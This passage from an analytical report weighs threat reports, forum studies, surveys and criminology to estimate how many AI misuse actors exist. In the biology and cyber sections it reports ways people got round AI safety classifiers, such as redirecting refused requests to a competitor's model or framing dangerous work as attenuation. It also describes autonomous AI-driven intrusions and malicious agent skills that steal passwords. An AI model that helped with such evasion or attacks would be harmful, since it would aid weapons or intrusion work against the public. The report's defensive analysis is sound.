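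A 2.5-fold relative improvement within a year would be large, though not impossible for a company that is building new detection tools. Guru and colleagues mention new classifiers (automated filters) aimed at the highest-risk actors, but they present these as a response to the study, so the classifiers probably came too late to explain much of the rise. Differences in record-keeping could also have contributed to the rise. A coding agent working through an intrusion leaves a fuller record than a few questions to a chatbot, so a shift toward agents would bring more of the riskier accounts into the dataset.

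The techniques offer some support for a real change. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, and both suggest the actor already had access. Development of malware and other attack tools fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. But these shifts are small compared with the jump in risk ratings, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Better detection of intruders could also have produced the shifts.

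A modest change in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising all of them by about 0.6 standard deviations would increase the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that would be a rise of about six points on a 100-point scale. More dangerous actors could cause such a rise, but so could better models, because the score includes how much the model contributed.

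The rise probably reflects some real change, but how much is uncertain. Under the table's assumption, and if detection of dangerous actors didn't get worse, a reasonable range for the second half is about 34% (no change) to 56%. Anthropic could narrow this range by running its earlier detection tools on the later traffic and counting the accounts they catch.

### Cases chosen for being unusual

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found, so they are a poor basis for estimating what share of misuse actors are spies or fraudsters. They can show that a type of actor exists and how much its members can do.

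The actors in these reports vary widely. An operator whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI to rebuild malware automatically whenever security products detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and demanded ransoms. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist took roughly 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including some that listed people's political opinions.

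Others did little or no hacking. An app studio based in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards. An analyst who classed the consultant by headcount and money alone would badly underestimate the harm per success, because the client was a state and the harm could reach much of the country's population.

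Failed attempts can also show persistence that a list of successful attacks would leave out. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and none of them worked.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This may be because, as Anthropic notes, the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work, or because people who misused these models were better at hiding it.

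### Five biology cases

The September report also describes five uses of Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. The users were working scientists, several with links to state programs:

- Developers ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. One request was for help with a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military research institute was to carry it out. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and the platform's developers arranged for refused requests to go to a competitor's model.
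- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged the help they gave to be mainly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller drafted an entire grant application in about an hour with Opus 5, a much stronger model. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier did not block it, in part because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
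- A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom toxins and a system for optimizing them. The stated goal was new painkillers and other drugs, but some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis.
- A researcher in a national program redesigned toxins on a computer and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The two toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from information about known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. These users were not novices, and they were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to verified users, an approach called trusted access.

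The cases are a reason to add state-linked scientists to a model of the population, but not to remove novices from it. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it is not available, not for the biology. It might never have noticed scientists doing identical work in a permitted country. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because that search started from state institutions, it would find state scientists but can't be used to estimate how many lone amateurs are trying.

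Anthropic says in its report that it does not know whether any of the five projects was meant to cause harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times the same thing. But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, described the users as state-sponsored developers of biological weapons.

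The biodefense scholar Gregory Koblentz, interviewed by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, was more doubtful. He said the published evidence can't establish any relationship to a weapons program. He pointed out that all the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons program, but an ambitious scientist in a blocked country might also do it to get the best tools. To judge a project's purpose, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications, institutions and funding, along with other evidence that the country has a weapons program.

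Outsiders can't make that check, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions, countries and specific agents. It did so partly to protect people who may have done nothing wrong. Readers therefore have to take the company's word. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a user of the social network X who complained about this.

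The cases include a handful of skilled and fairly persistent users, but they provide no usable estimate, for the expected harm formula, of how many want to hurt anyone. An analyst could count these users as misuse actors if Anthropic prohibits their activity because it could cause harm, but counting them as would-be attackers would require evidence of intent that Anthropic doesn't have.

Few of the conversations that get flagged as dangerous may come from misuse actors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that accidentally disabled both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biology requests by Anthropic's contractors. When Anthropic discovered this, it had a Claude model check every user message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757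 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not representative of the public, but counting each flagged conversation as a misuse actor would have given a total of more than a thousand when reviewers found no clear case.

### What other companies can see

Like Anthropic, every other AI provider can examine only the requests made to its own models. OpenAI, for example, can't see what its users ask Claude or an open-weight model. Misuse actors often combine providers. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and for suggesting replies, so each provider saw only a fragment of the operation. If each reported its fragment separately, a reader might count several minor actors instead of one large one.

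Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins. Its Threat Intelligence Group publishes the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose November edition covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. In the May edition, Google listed its sources as Gemini, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, its incident response unit. Investigating a break-in can reveal attackers who never use Gemini, including those running open-weight models on their own machines. But Mandiant arrives after something has gone wrong, so it is unlikely to learn of attempts that failed early or intrusions that nobody noticed.

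The main case in the November edition is what Google believes to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that the attackers' system watched for security patches to widely used software, worked out what flaw each patch fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it. The system used both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own hardware, so no single AI provider could have seen the whole operation.

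Google knows less about the people. It described them as Russian-speaking because of comments in their code, but did not name a group or a state. Comments are weak evidence because programmers copy code and can plant false clues. An analyst can partly judge their skill from the software, but would struggle to say how many people were involved or how persistent they are. Google also found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Quieter operations are harder to find, so there may have been fully automated attacks before the first one Google found.

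Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws the software's maker didn't yet know about) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. The increase suggests that attacks are becoming more common, but not necessarily that there are more attackers, because one group can exploit many flaws. In October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. The number of attempts can therefore grow much faster than the number of successes.

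Speed also makes persistence harder to measure. CyberInsider, citing Google's third-quarter edition, reports that one financially motivated actor built and launched a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. An analyst who assumes that anyone active for only a few hours is a dabbler would misclassify this actor.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). This is an assumption, not a measured share. If it is right, AI misuse actors in cybercrime are nearly the same population as cybercriminals, and older evidence about cybercriminals becomes much more useful for counting them.

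Microsoft can observe attacks on customers of its software and cloud services, whichever AI model the attacker uses. Its work overlaps with Anthropic's in at least one case. Anthropic says Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the method the Russian espionage operator used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. This overlap makes Anthropic's account more credible. Some methods of estimating how many actors remain undetected also start from overlaps between separately compiled lists.

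That works only if the lists are separate. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches includes some results from the 832-account study. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon 11 months of their data and added a twelfth month for their own publication. Where the two publications agree on those results, neither independently confirms the other.

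## What criminal forums, surveys and criminology show

AI companies' records leave out people who use other tools, avoid detection or don't seem worth investigating. Some of these people discuss their methods on criminal forums, and others admit in surveys to what they have done. Criminologists have decades of data on how often offenders commit crimes and when they stop. These sources also have selection biases, but different ones from threat reports.

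### Three years of forum threads

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how members of cybercrime forums talk about and use generative AI. The title names two possible futures. In the first, anyone can buy a package of AI agents that does the work of a whole criminal gang. In the second, people use coding assistants to save time, and cybercrime otherwise stays much the same.

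The researchers searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, for words such as "LLM", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept every matching thread that started after the beginning of November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. This gave them 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025.

That total overstates how much the forums discuss AI, because the search terms "model" and "prompt" have other meanings and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread. The researchers used a language model to sort the threads, and it placed 97.3% of them outside its categories for AI-assisted coding and hacking.

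They used topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, of which they analyzed 11 that concerned AI. These topics never had more than 100 threads a month. On six boards devoted to AI, the method failed to assign 43.7% of threads to any topic, so the counts are too low. The counts still show that interest shifted from AI-written articles and chatbot reviews in 2023 to coding assistants and fear of job losses in 2025.

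Hughes and colleagues drew their main findings from reading threads. They examined 3,203 closely: 300 from a random sample, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that the language model had picked out as relevant to AI coding or hacking. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed, but the researchers found that these would have been "wholly misleading" by themselves, because nearly all were about coding, and other uses were far more common in the random sample. A company that studies only its best-documented accounts risks being misled in the same way.

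### What forum members gained from AI

AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. These users saved time on ordinary tasks, such as finding the cause of an error, often in their day jobs or hobby projects. They said users need to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware.

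Many novices asked for free access to "Dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these products helped novices learn or build working tools. The developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. The forums are also full of ready-made attack scripts, which are simpler for novices to use and work without AI.

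Most of the criminal or dubious use was in schemes that already relied on automation. Members filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, produced cheap ebooks and wrote messages for romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Members also sold sexual images. In 2023, one offered to make a fake nude of "any girl" for $1, or 90 pictures for $75.

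Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. Coding with Claude was common on the forums from January 2026, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Other members announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. The researchers concluded that AI coding had become a new baseline and that only already skilled people used it effectively.

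These are judgments based on reading, not measurements. The study doesn't estimate what share of novices or skilled members benefited. It covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and most state hackers.

The argument also depends partly on what forum members don't discuss. Members might keep a profitable method to themselves, but Hughes and colleagues reply that someone would then have started selling tools or guides, as has happened with earlier methods. This reply is persuasive for specialist criminal products but weaker for general AI agents, because members can buy those from ordinary companies instead of from criminals. The researchers themselves noticed that when members asked for bots that could browse shopping sites, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

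The study covers threads rather than people, so it gives no number of actors for a population model. It suggests that up to mid-2026 the typical forum member who misused AI sought small sums of money, made many attempts and did little damage with each. It also suggests that AI gave novice hackers close to zero uplift on average.

### Why Anthropic reached a different conclusion

Anthropic's researchers concluded from accounts the company had banned that misuse actors were moving toward riskier activities without having to become more skilled. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. He calls modern AI systems "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm, and expects small open models without safeguards to pass from person to person as hacking scripts once did.

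Different dates can't explain much of the conflict, because the banned accounts date from March 2025 to March 2026, and the forum data cover that whole year and the following three months.

The forum research and Anthropic's cases cover different people, which explains more of the discrepancy between them. Anthropic's cases include state-backed spies and extortion groups, who have little reason to post on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of using AI for ransomware or for managing networks of hijacked computers, which fits the idea that people doing these things with AI were not on the forums. But this doesn't explain Anthropic's low-skilled cases, since low-skilled people are the ones you would expect to find there.

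What people write on forums or ask Claude for could differ from what they do. Forum members may hide their successes or exaggerate them. A request to Claude is closer to an action, but someone who has asked for malware hasn't necessarily used it.

Account selection probably matters most, because Anthropic's study favored long, busy accounts over those of novices who tried briefly and gave up. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that more sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If so, the sample is missing both the least persistent novices and the most careful experts, which makes the gap in capability between novices and experts look smaller than it is.

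The two findings can even both be true, because they answer different questions. Hughes and colleagues ask how often novices succeed. Anthropic's data show how many of the serious operations it found involve novices. In a hypothetical year, 10,000 novices and 500 skilled actors try to break into companies with the help of AI:

| Type of actor | Number | Share who run a serious operation | Serious operations |
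|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Skilled | 500 | 20% | 100 |

A company that found every serious operation would report that novices ran half of them. But a researcher reading the novices' posts would see 99 out of 100 novices fail and conclude that AI doesn't help beginners much.

The example also shows that forum research can miss a large increase in harm to victims. Suppose that without AI only 0.2% of the novices would have succeeded. AI would then have increased serious operations by novices from 20 to 100, but the failure rate on the forum would have fallen only from 99.8% to 99%, which nobody could detect by reading a few hundred threads. Average uplift can therefore be close to zero even when a minority of novices is dangerous, so a model should give novices a range of success rates instead of a single low figure.

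### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The forum data end just before AI-assisted cyberattacks seem to have increased. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The change was recent. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Either attacks increased very quickly or news of them took weeks to reach the agency.

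The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. Developers built them to test an organization's defenses, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but exploit only known weaknesses.

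*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina that required little direction from the attacker. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

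This evidence supports Anthropic's view of what actors with little skill can now do, and it weakens two of the forum findings. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no use of agents for attacks, and forum members complained that models they could run themselves were slow and much less useful. By November, however, the NCSC was describing open models as "capable".

But the evidence doesn't establish that novices are behind the rise. Rudimentary instructions may come from a beginner or from an expert saving time, and Loui's examples involve groups that CrowdStrike already tracks. The NCSC also agrees with Hughes and colleagues that AI has mostly made familiar methods cheaper and faster. It said the agents' tools give a typical attacker no capability they would otherwise lack.

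*Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey in which 16 security firms reported that breaches had increased by 30% to 100%. The sample is small, and these firms profit from concern about attacks. But some were so busy that they turned victims away, so their caseloads may understate the increase.

Even an exact count of breaches would not show how many actors there are, because the same actors may be attacking more often. The NCSC's description of faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks mainly suggests more attempts per actor. Noisy attacks are also easier to notice, so reported incidents may have risen faster than attacks.

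Actors are also becoming harder to count. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each target, so one group may look like several. Grouping attacks by tool would also combine actors with very different goals, because they share frameworks. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework that the NCSC says is getting the most attention.

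NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but will probably increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, an analyst can still use older evidence about motives while updating estimates of how many attempts they make.

### Surveys of people who make sexual deepfakes

For some harms, the misuse actors are mostly ordinary people who would never visit a criminal forum. The best-studied example is sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images, videos or recordings of real people. Enough people make them that researchers can find out who does by surveying the public. A survey like this wouldn't work for ransomware because so few people are involved.

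Good figures on how many people commit deepfake abuse are still rare. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a research review, describes work on this question as scant. One reason is that many surveys combine deepfakes with other kinds of image abuse, such as sharing an ex-partner's real photographs.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) summarizes the results of the largest recent survey, which covers adults in three countries. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, and Paul, writing for the broadcaster LBC, reported the share who had made a deepfake. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* and *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026)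 each report a survey of teenagers.

| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Share who said they had done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Hedrih | More than 7,000 people in Australia, the UK and the US | Creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes | 3.2% |
| Desroches and colleagues | 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales | Creating any kind of deepfake, sexual or not | Almost 5% |
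| Common Sense Media | 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 | "Have you ever made AI sexual content — or know someone who has?" | 8% had made it (boys 11%, girls 4%) |
| Steel | 557 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Creating images with "nudification" software, with or without consent | 55.3% |

None of these figures exactly measures the share of people who have made a sexual deepfake of someone without consent. The 3.2% includes people who only shared an image or threatened to, and someone who forwards an image hasn't necessarily used AI. The survey in England and Wales counted harmless jokes and political satire. Common Sense Media's question doesn't mention consent or whether the image showed a real person.

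Steel's figure is nearly seven times Common Sense Media's, although both describe their samples as nationally representative. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error are only about 4 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference in questions doesn't explain it either, because Steel asked only about nudified images, which are one kind of AI sexual content, and the narrower question should have produced the lower number.

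Reports from victims suggest that Steel's survey is the outlier. In it, 36.3% of teenagers said that someone had created an image of them without consent. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by the child protection organization Thorn, 6% said they had been direct victims. Use may have grown between the surveys, but Common Sense Media's 8% fits much better with Thorn's result than with Steel's.

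People may also answer falsely. Common Sense Media believes its figure could be too low, because teenagers may not want to admit such behavior, and some teenagers in its focus groups thought so too. Careless answers make a figure too high when few people have done something. If 2% of adults had really committed this abuse and 1.2% of the others ticked the wrong box, a survey would report 3.2%, and more than a third of the admissions would be mistakes.

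A reasonable assumption for a model is that 1% to 3% of adults have ever made a sexual deepfake without consent, with a higher share among teenagers. In a country with 50 million adults, that would be 500,000 to 1.5 million people, though fewer would be active in a single year. The total is still far larger than any plausible number of people breaking into company networks, and hardly any of the people making deepfakes would appear in a threat report.

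The number could also grow quickly. According to Paul, more than one in ten respondents in England and Wales said they would make a deepfake, at least twice as many as had already made one. Turner reports in Digit, a news site, that almost one in six had made one or would do so. These answers cover all kinds of deepfake, but they suggest that something other than principle is holding many potential actors back.

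Skill isn't much of a barrier, since the young creators in Thorn's survey found the tools through app stores and search engines. Motives vary more. Many offenders regard what they did as a joke, as the title of Hedrih's article indicates. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, based partly on interviews with 10 perpetrators, describes a person who circulated images of an ex-partner and considered ruining the victim's career. An analyst might treat jokers and vengeful ex-partners as separate types, because a small obstacle is more likely to stop someone who is joking than someone with a grudge. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each type is.

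### A few people commit much of the crime

Surveys like these count everyone who has offended at least once. Expected harm also depends on the number of attempts per actor, which varies enormously in most kinds of crime.

In the classic *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), the criminologists Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin studied 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from age 10 to 18. Police records linked 3,475 of them to at least one offense.

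| Offenses on record | Boys | Total offenses | Share of all offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,613 | 1,613 | 16% |
| Two to four | 1,235 | 3,296 | 32% |
| Five or more | 627 | 5,305 | 52% |

The 627 "chronic" offenders were 6% of the boys and committed just over half of the offenses. Luck alone would produce some concentration, but if the same number of offenses had been spread at random among the boys, only about 40 would have had five or more. Police attention may have added to the concentration, because officers tend to watch boys they already know.

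Chronic offenders are easier to identify afterward than in advance. If the police had stopped every boy immediately after his fifth offense, they would have prevented 2,170 offenses, or 21% of the total, rather than the 52% that chronic offenders committed. An AI provider that waits for a clear pattern before banning someone faces the same limit.

Cybercrime appears to follow a similar pattern. Van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt (2021) studied people who deface websites, using an archive where defacers report their own attacks. They found several kinds of career, with a small minority attacking often and many others attacking rarely or briefly. People who report their own attacks want recognition, so the pattern may differ among criminals who prefer to stay hidden.

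*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users install to give an AI agent new abilities. A malicious skill can steal passwords or make the agent act against its user. The researchers searched all the skills for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287. They ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords, examined by hand the 762 that did something suspicious, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

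A single actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%), using a template to impersonate one brand after another. The other 72 skills came from at most 72 actors, so counting each malicious skill as one actor would give 157 actors when there were at most 73.

The 54.1% is a share of skills, not of victims or damage. Liu and colleagues could also have missed malicious skills that didn't match their patterns. Skills made from a template are probably easier to find than unique ones, which would make this actor's share look too large. If the same person also published under other identities, the share would be too small.

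When a few actors make most of the attempts, the average number of attempts per actor is misleading. If 95 actors make one attempt each and five make 100 each, the average is about six, which describes none of them. An estimate of expected harm based on that average is right only if the frequent actors are no more skilled or destructive than the rest. Modeling them as a separate type is safer, even if the analyst has to guess how many there are.

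### How long offenders stay active

Most people who commit crimes start young and soon stop, though a minority continue for decades. Offending rises through the teenage years, peaks in the late teens or early twenties, and then falls, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve.

Evidence collected at one moment overrepresents the minority of actors who stay active for a long time. Suppose that over a year 900 people misuse an AI system for one month each and 100 do so all year. In a typical month, 75 short-term actors and all 100 long-term actors are active. Long-term actors therefore make up 57% of that month's actors but only 10% of the year's. An analyst who multiplied the monthly total of 175 by 12 would get 2,100 actors, more than twice the real number.

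Forums may be a poor guide to how cybercrime careers now begin. Hughes and colleagues found members complaining of falling traffic and an aging membership, and acknowledged that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. Some newcomers stay on the forums because they value the company and reputation that come with learning to hack, and many members dislike the idea of talking to a chatbot instead. AI instruction may therefore attract fewer new criminals than its technical quality would suggest.

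Job losses could draw more skilled developers into cybercrime. From 2025, forum members increasingly worried about AI replacing programmers, and freelancers complained of falling prices. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's greatest effect on cybercrime may come from unemployed developers turning to fraud and other crime. This is still speculation, but such a shift would increase both the number of actors and their average skill.

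After people join, the work is often dull. Criminals rent out attack tools and hacked computers, and somebody has to maintain the servers, answer customers and replace whatever has been shut down. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied this work and found that it left many workers underpaid, bored and overworked. Much of it requires patience more than technical skill, so a model that treats everyone in a criminal business as a hacker will overestimate the group's skill.

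Boredom also gives people a reason to quit, which AI may be removing. In the first half of 2026, forum members who discussed AI agents were mostly using them for administration, maintenance and running bots. If agents take over the tedious work, some criminal careers may last longer, and an attack can continue while the person behind it does something else. Martin quotes the NCSC's warning about an attacker that "never gets tired of asking". A model of AI misuse therefore needs separate estimates of how long people stay involved and how long their software continues an attack.

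## Estimating how many actors go unseen

Threat reports, forums and surveys each reveal only some misuse actors, but the formula for expected harm includes all of them. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Criminologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many offenders the police have never caught.

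Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for AI misuse actors. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the nearest use. It estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log and found that the result can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the output.

### Two overlapping lists

Suppose company A identifies 400 misuse actors in a year, company B identifies 300, and 60 are on both lists. These figures are invented, as are those in all the examples below that involve AI companies. A found 60 of B's 300 actors, or 20%. If A is just as good at finding everyone else, then its 400 actors are 20% of the total:

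Estimated total = 400 / (60 / 300) = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two lists name 640 different actors, so about 1,360 are on neither. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 400 either way.

The calculation uses B's list to estimate what share of actors A misses. The estimate is valid only if being on one list does not change an actor's chance of being on the other, and if the analyst can tell which actors are on both.

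A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. If only six actors were on both lists, the estimate would be 20,000, and one more match would cut it to about 17,000. Published overlaps between AI companies are even smaller. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted the same actor that Anthropic had described in a threat report. With one known match, finding a second would halve the estimate. More matches probably exist, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

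### One list with repeat sightings

A company can also make an estimate from its own records if it tracks how often it finds each actor. Suppose it has seen 1,000 actors in a year: 700 once, 180 twice and 120 more often. A formula devised by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number it has never seen:

Unseen actors ≥ (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice) = 700² / (2 × 180) ≈ 1,360

The total is then at least 2,360. (It is a coincidence that both examples leave about 1,360 actors unseen.)

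The idea is that if most known actors have turned up only once, the company rarely catches anyone and must be missing many. The exact formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random, independent events happen. If a company sees an actor λ times a year on average, the chances of seeing that actor zero, one or two times are:

P(0) = e^(−λ)

P(1) = λ e^(−λ)

P(2) = λ² e^(−λ) / 2

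Squaring P(1) and dividing by twice P(2) gives e^(−λ), which is P(0). The analyst can therefore estimate the number of actors never seen from the numbers seen once and twice, without knowing λ.

If some actors are easier to find than others, the formula underestimates the number of unseen actors, because the easy ones account for most of the repeat sightings. Suppose there are 1,000 careless actors, whom the company sees once a year on average, and 1,000 careful ones, whom it sees once every ten years on average. In a year, the company would miss about 1,270 of these 2,000 actors, but the formula would give an estimate of only about 560.

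The first example shows signs of this problem. If all the actors had been equally easy to find, the company would have seen only about 35 of them three or more times, but it saw 120. The real number of unseen actors is therefore probably well above 1,360.

### Estimates of real offenders

In *Estimating the Size of Criminal Populations*, an early application to crime, Rossmo and Routledge (1990) studied fugitives and street prostitutes in Vancouver. They found that people reacted to police contact in ways that made later encounters rarer than expected. This would inflate the population estimate, so they used other data to compensate.

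In *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003) applied the one-list approach to five Dutch police regions.

| Offense | Caught once | Caught twice | Caught three or more times | Estimated offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal gun possession, 1998–1999 | 2,561 | 72 | 5 | 62,722 (95% interval 43,973 to 81,471) |
| Drunk driving, 2000 | 8,877 | 481 | 61 | At least 113,771 |

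By these estimates, the police had caught about 4% of the gun owners and at most 8% of the drunk drivers.

Instead of Chao's formula, the researchers used a regression to estimate each offender's chance of arrest from age, sex, region and criminal record. An arrested offender who had a 25% chance of being caught represents four offenders, three of whom weren't caught. Accounting for these differences raised the estimate for drunk drivers from 78,710 to 113,771. A statistical test showed that the drivers still differed in ways the data didn't explain, so the researchers treated the higher figure as a minimum. An AI company could do something similar using actors' skills or goals, which would also give it a separate estimate for each type of actor.

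Most cybercrime estimates count attacks or websites instead of people. In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) combined three lists of attacks on Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022. The lists came from the police, a firm that helps victims recover, and the sites where ransomware groups publish data stolen from victims who refuse to pay. The researchers tried six statistical models.

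| Company size | Known attacks | Known attacks on more than one list | Estimated total, preferred model | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57 | 19 | 138 | 129 to 226 |
| Medium | 88 | 27 | 219 | 199 to 362 |
| Small | 332 | 12 | 2,705 | 1,083 to 12,310 |

Meurs and colleagues rejected their estimate for small companies as unreliable because the overlap was so small that the result depended mostly on the choice of model. They considered the other two estimates reliable and consistent with a national survey of businesses. But the survey put the yearly risk of an attack at 3.2% for large companies, compared with 1.3% in their study. They suggested the survey may have included failed attacks and indirect victims.

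How complete a list appears also depends on what the analyst counts. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two lists of fraudulent websites over 80 days. Together, the lists covered about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses that the scammers used. Neither percentage measures the share of scammers the lists covered.

Macdonald (2016) estimated the number of buyers, sellers and money launderers on three websites that traded in stolen financial data. Few of them appeared on more than one site, and the results suggested that the market was much larger than its visible part.

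### Bans and unlinked accounts

Bans make Chao's formula unreliable because they can prevent a second sighting. Suppose bans drove away half the actors the company would otherwise have seen twice. Without bans, it would have seen 520 actors once and 360 twice, and the formula would have given about 380 unseen actors instead of 1,360. Bans therefore raise the estimate, so it is no longer a safe minimum. If every ban worked perfectly, nobody would appear twice and the formula would divide by zero. If the estimate jumps when a company starts banning people faster, bans may be inflating it. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that prison has the same effect on arrest data.

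Some banned actors come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that was probably Russian. But actors who return are likely to be unusually persistent, so they are a poor guide to how often the company would have seen the others again.

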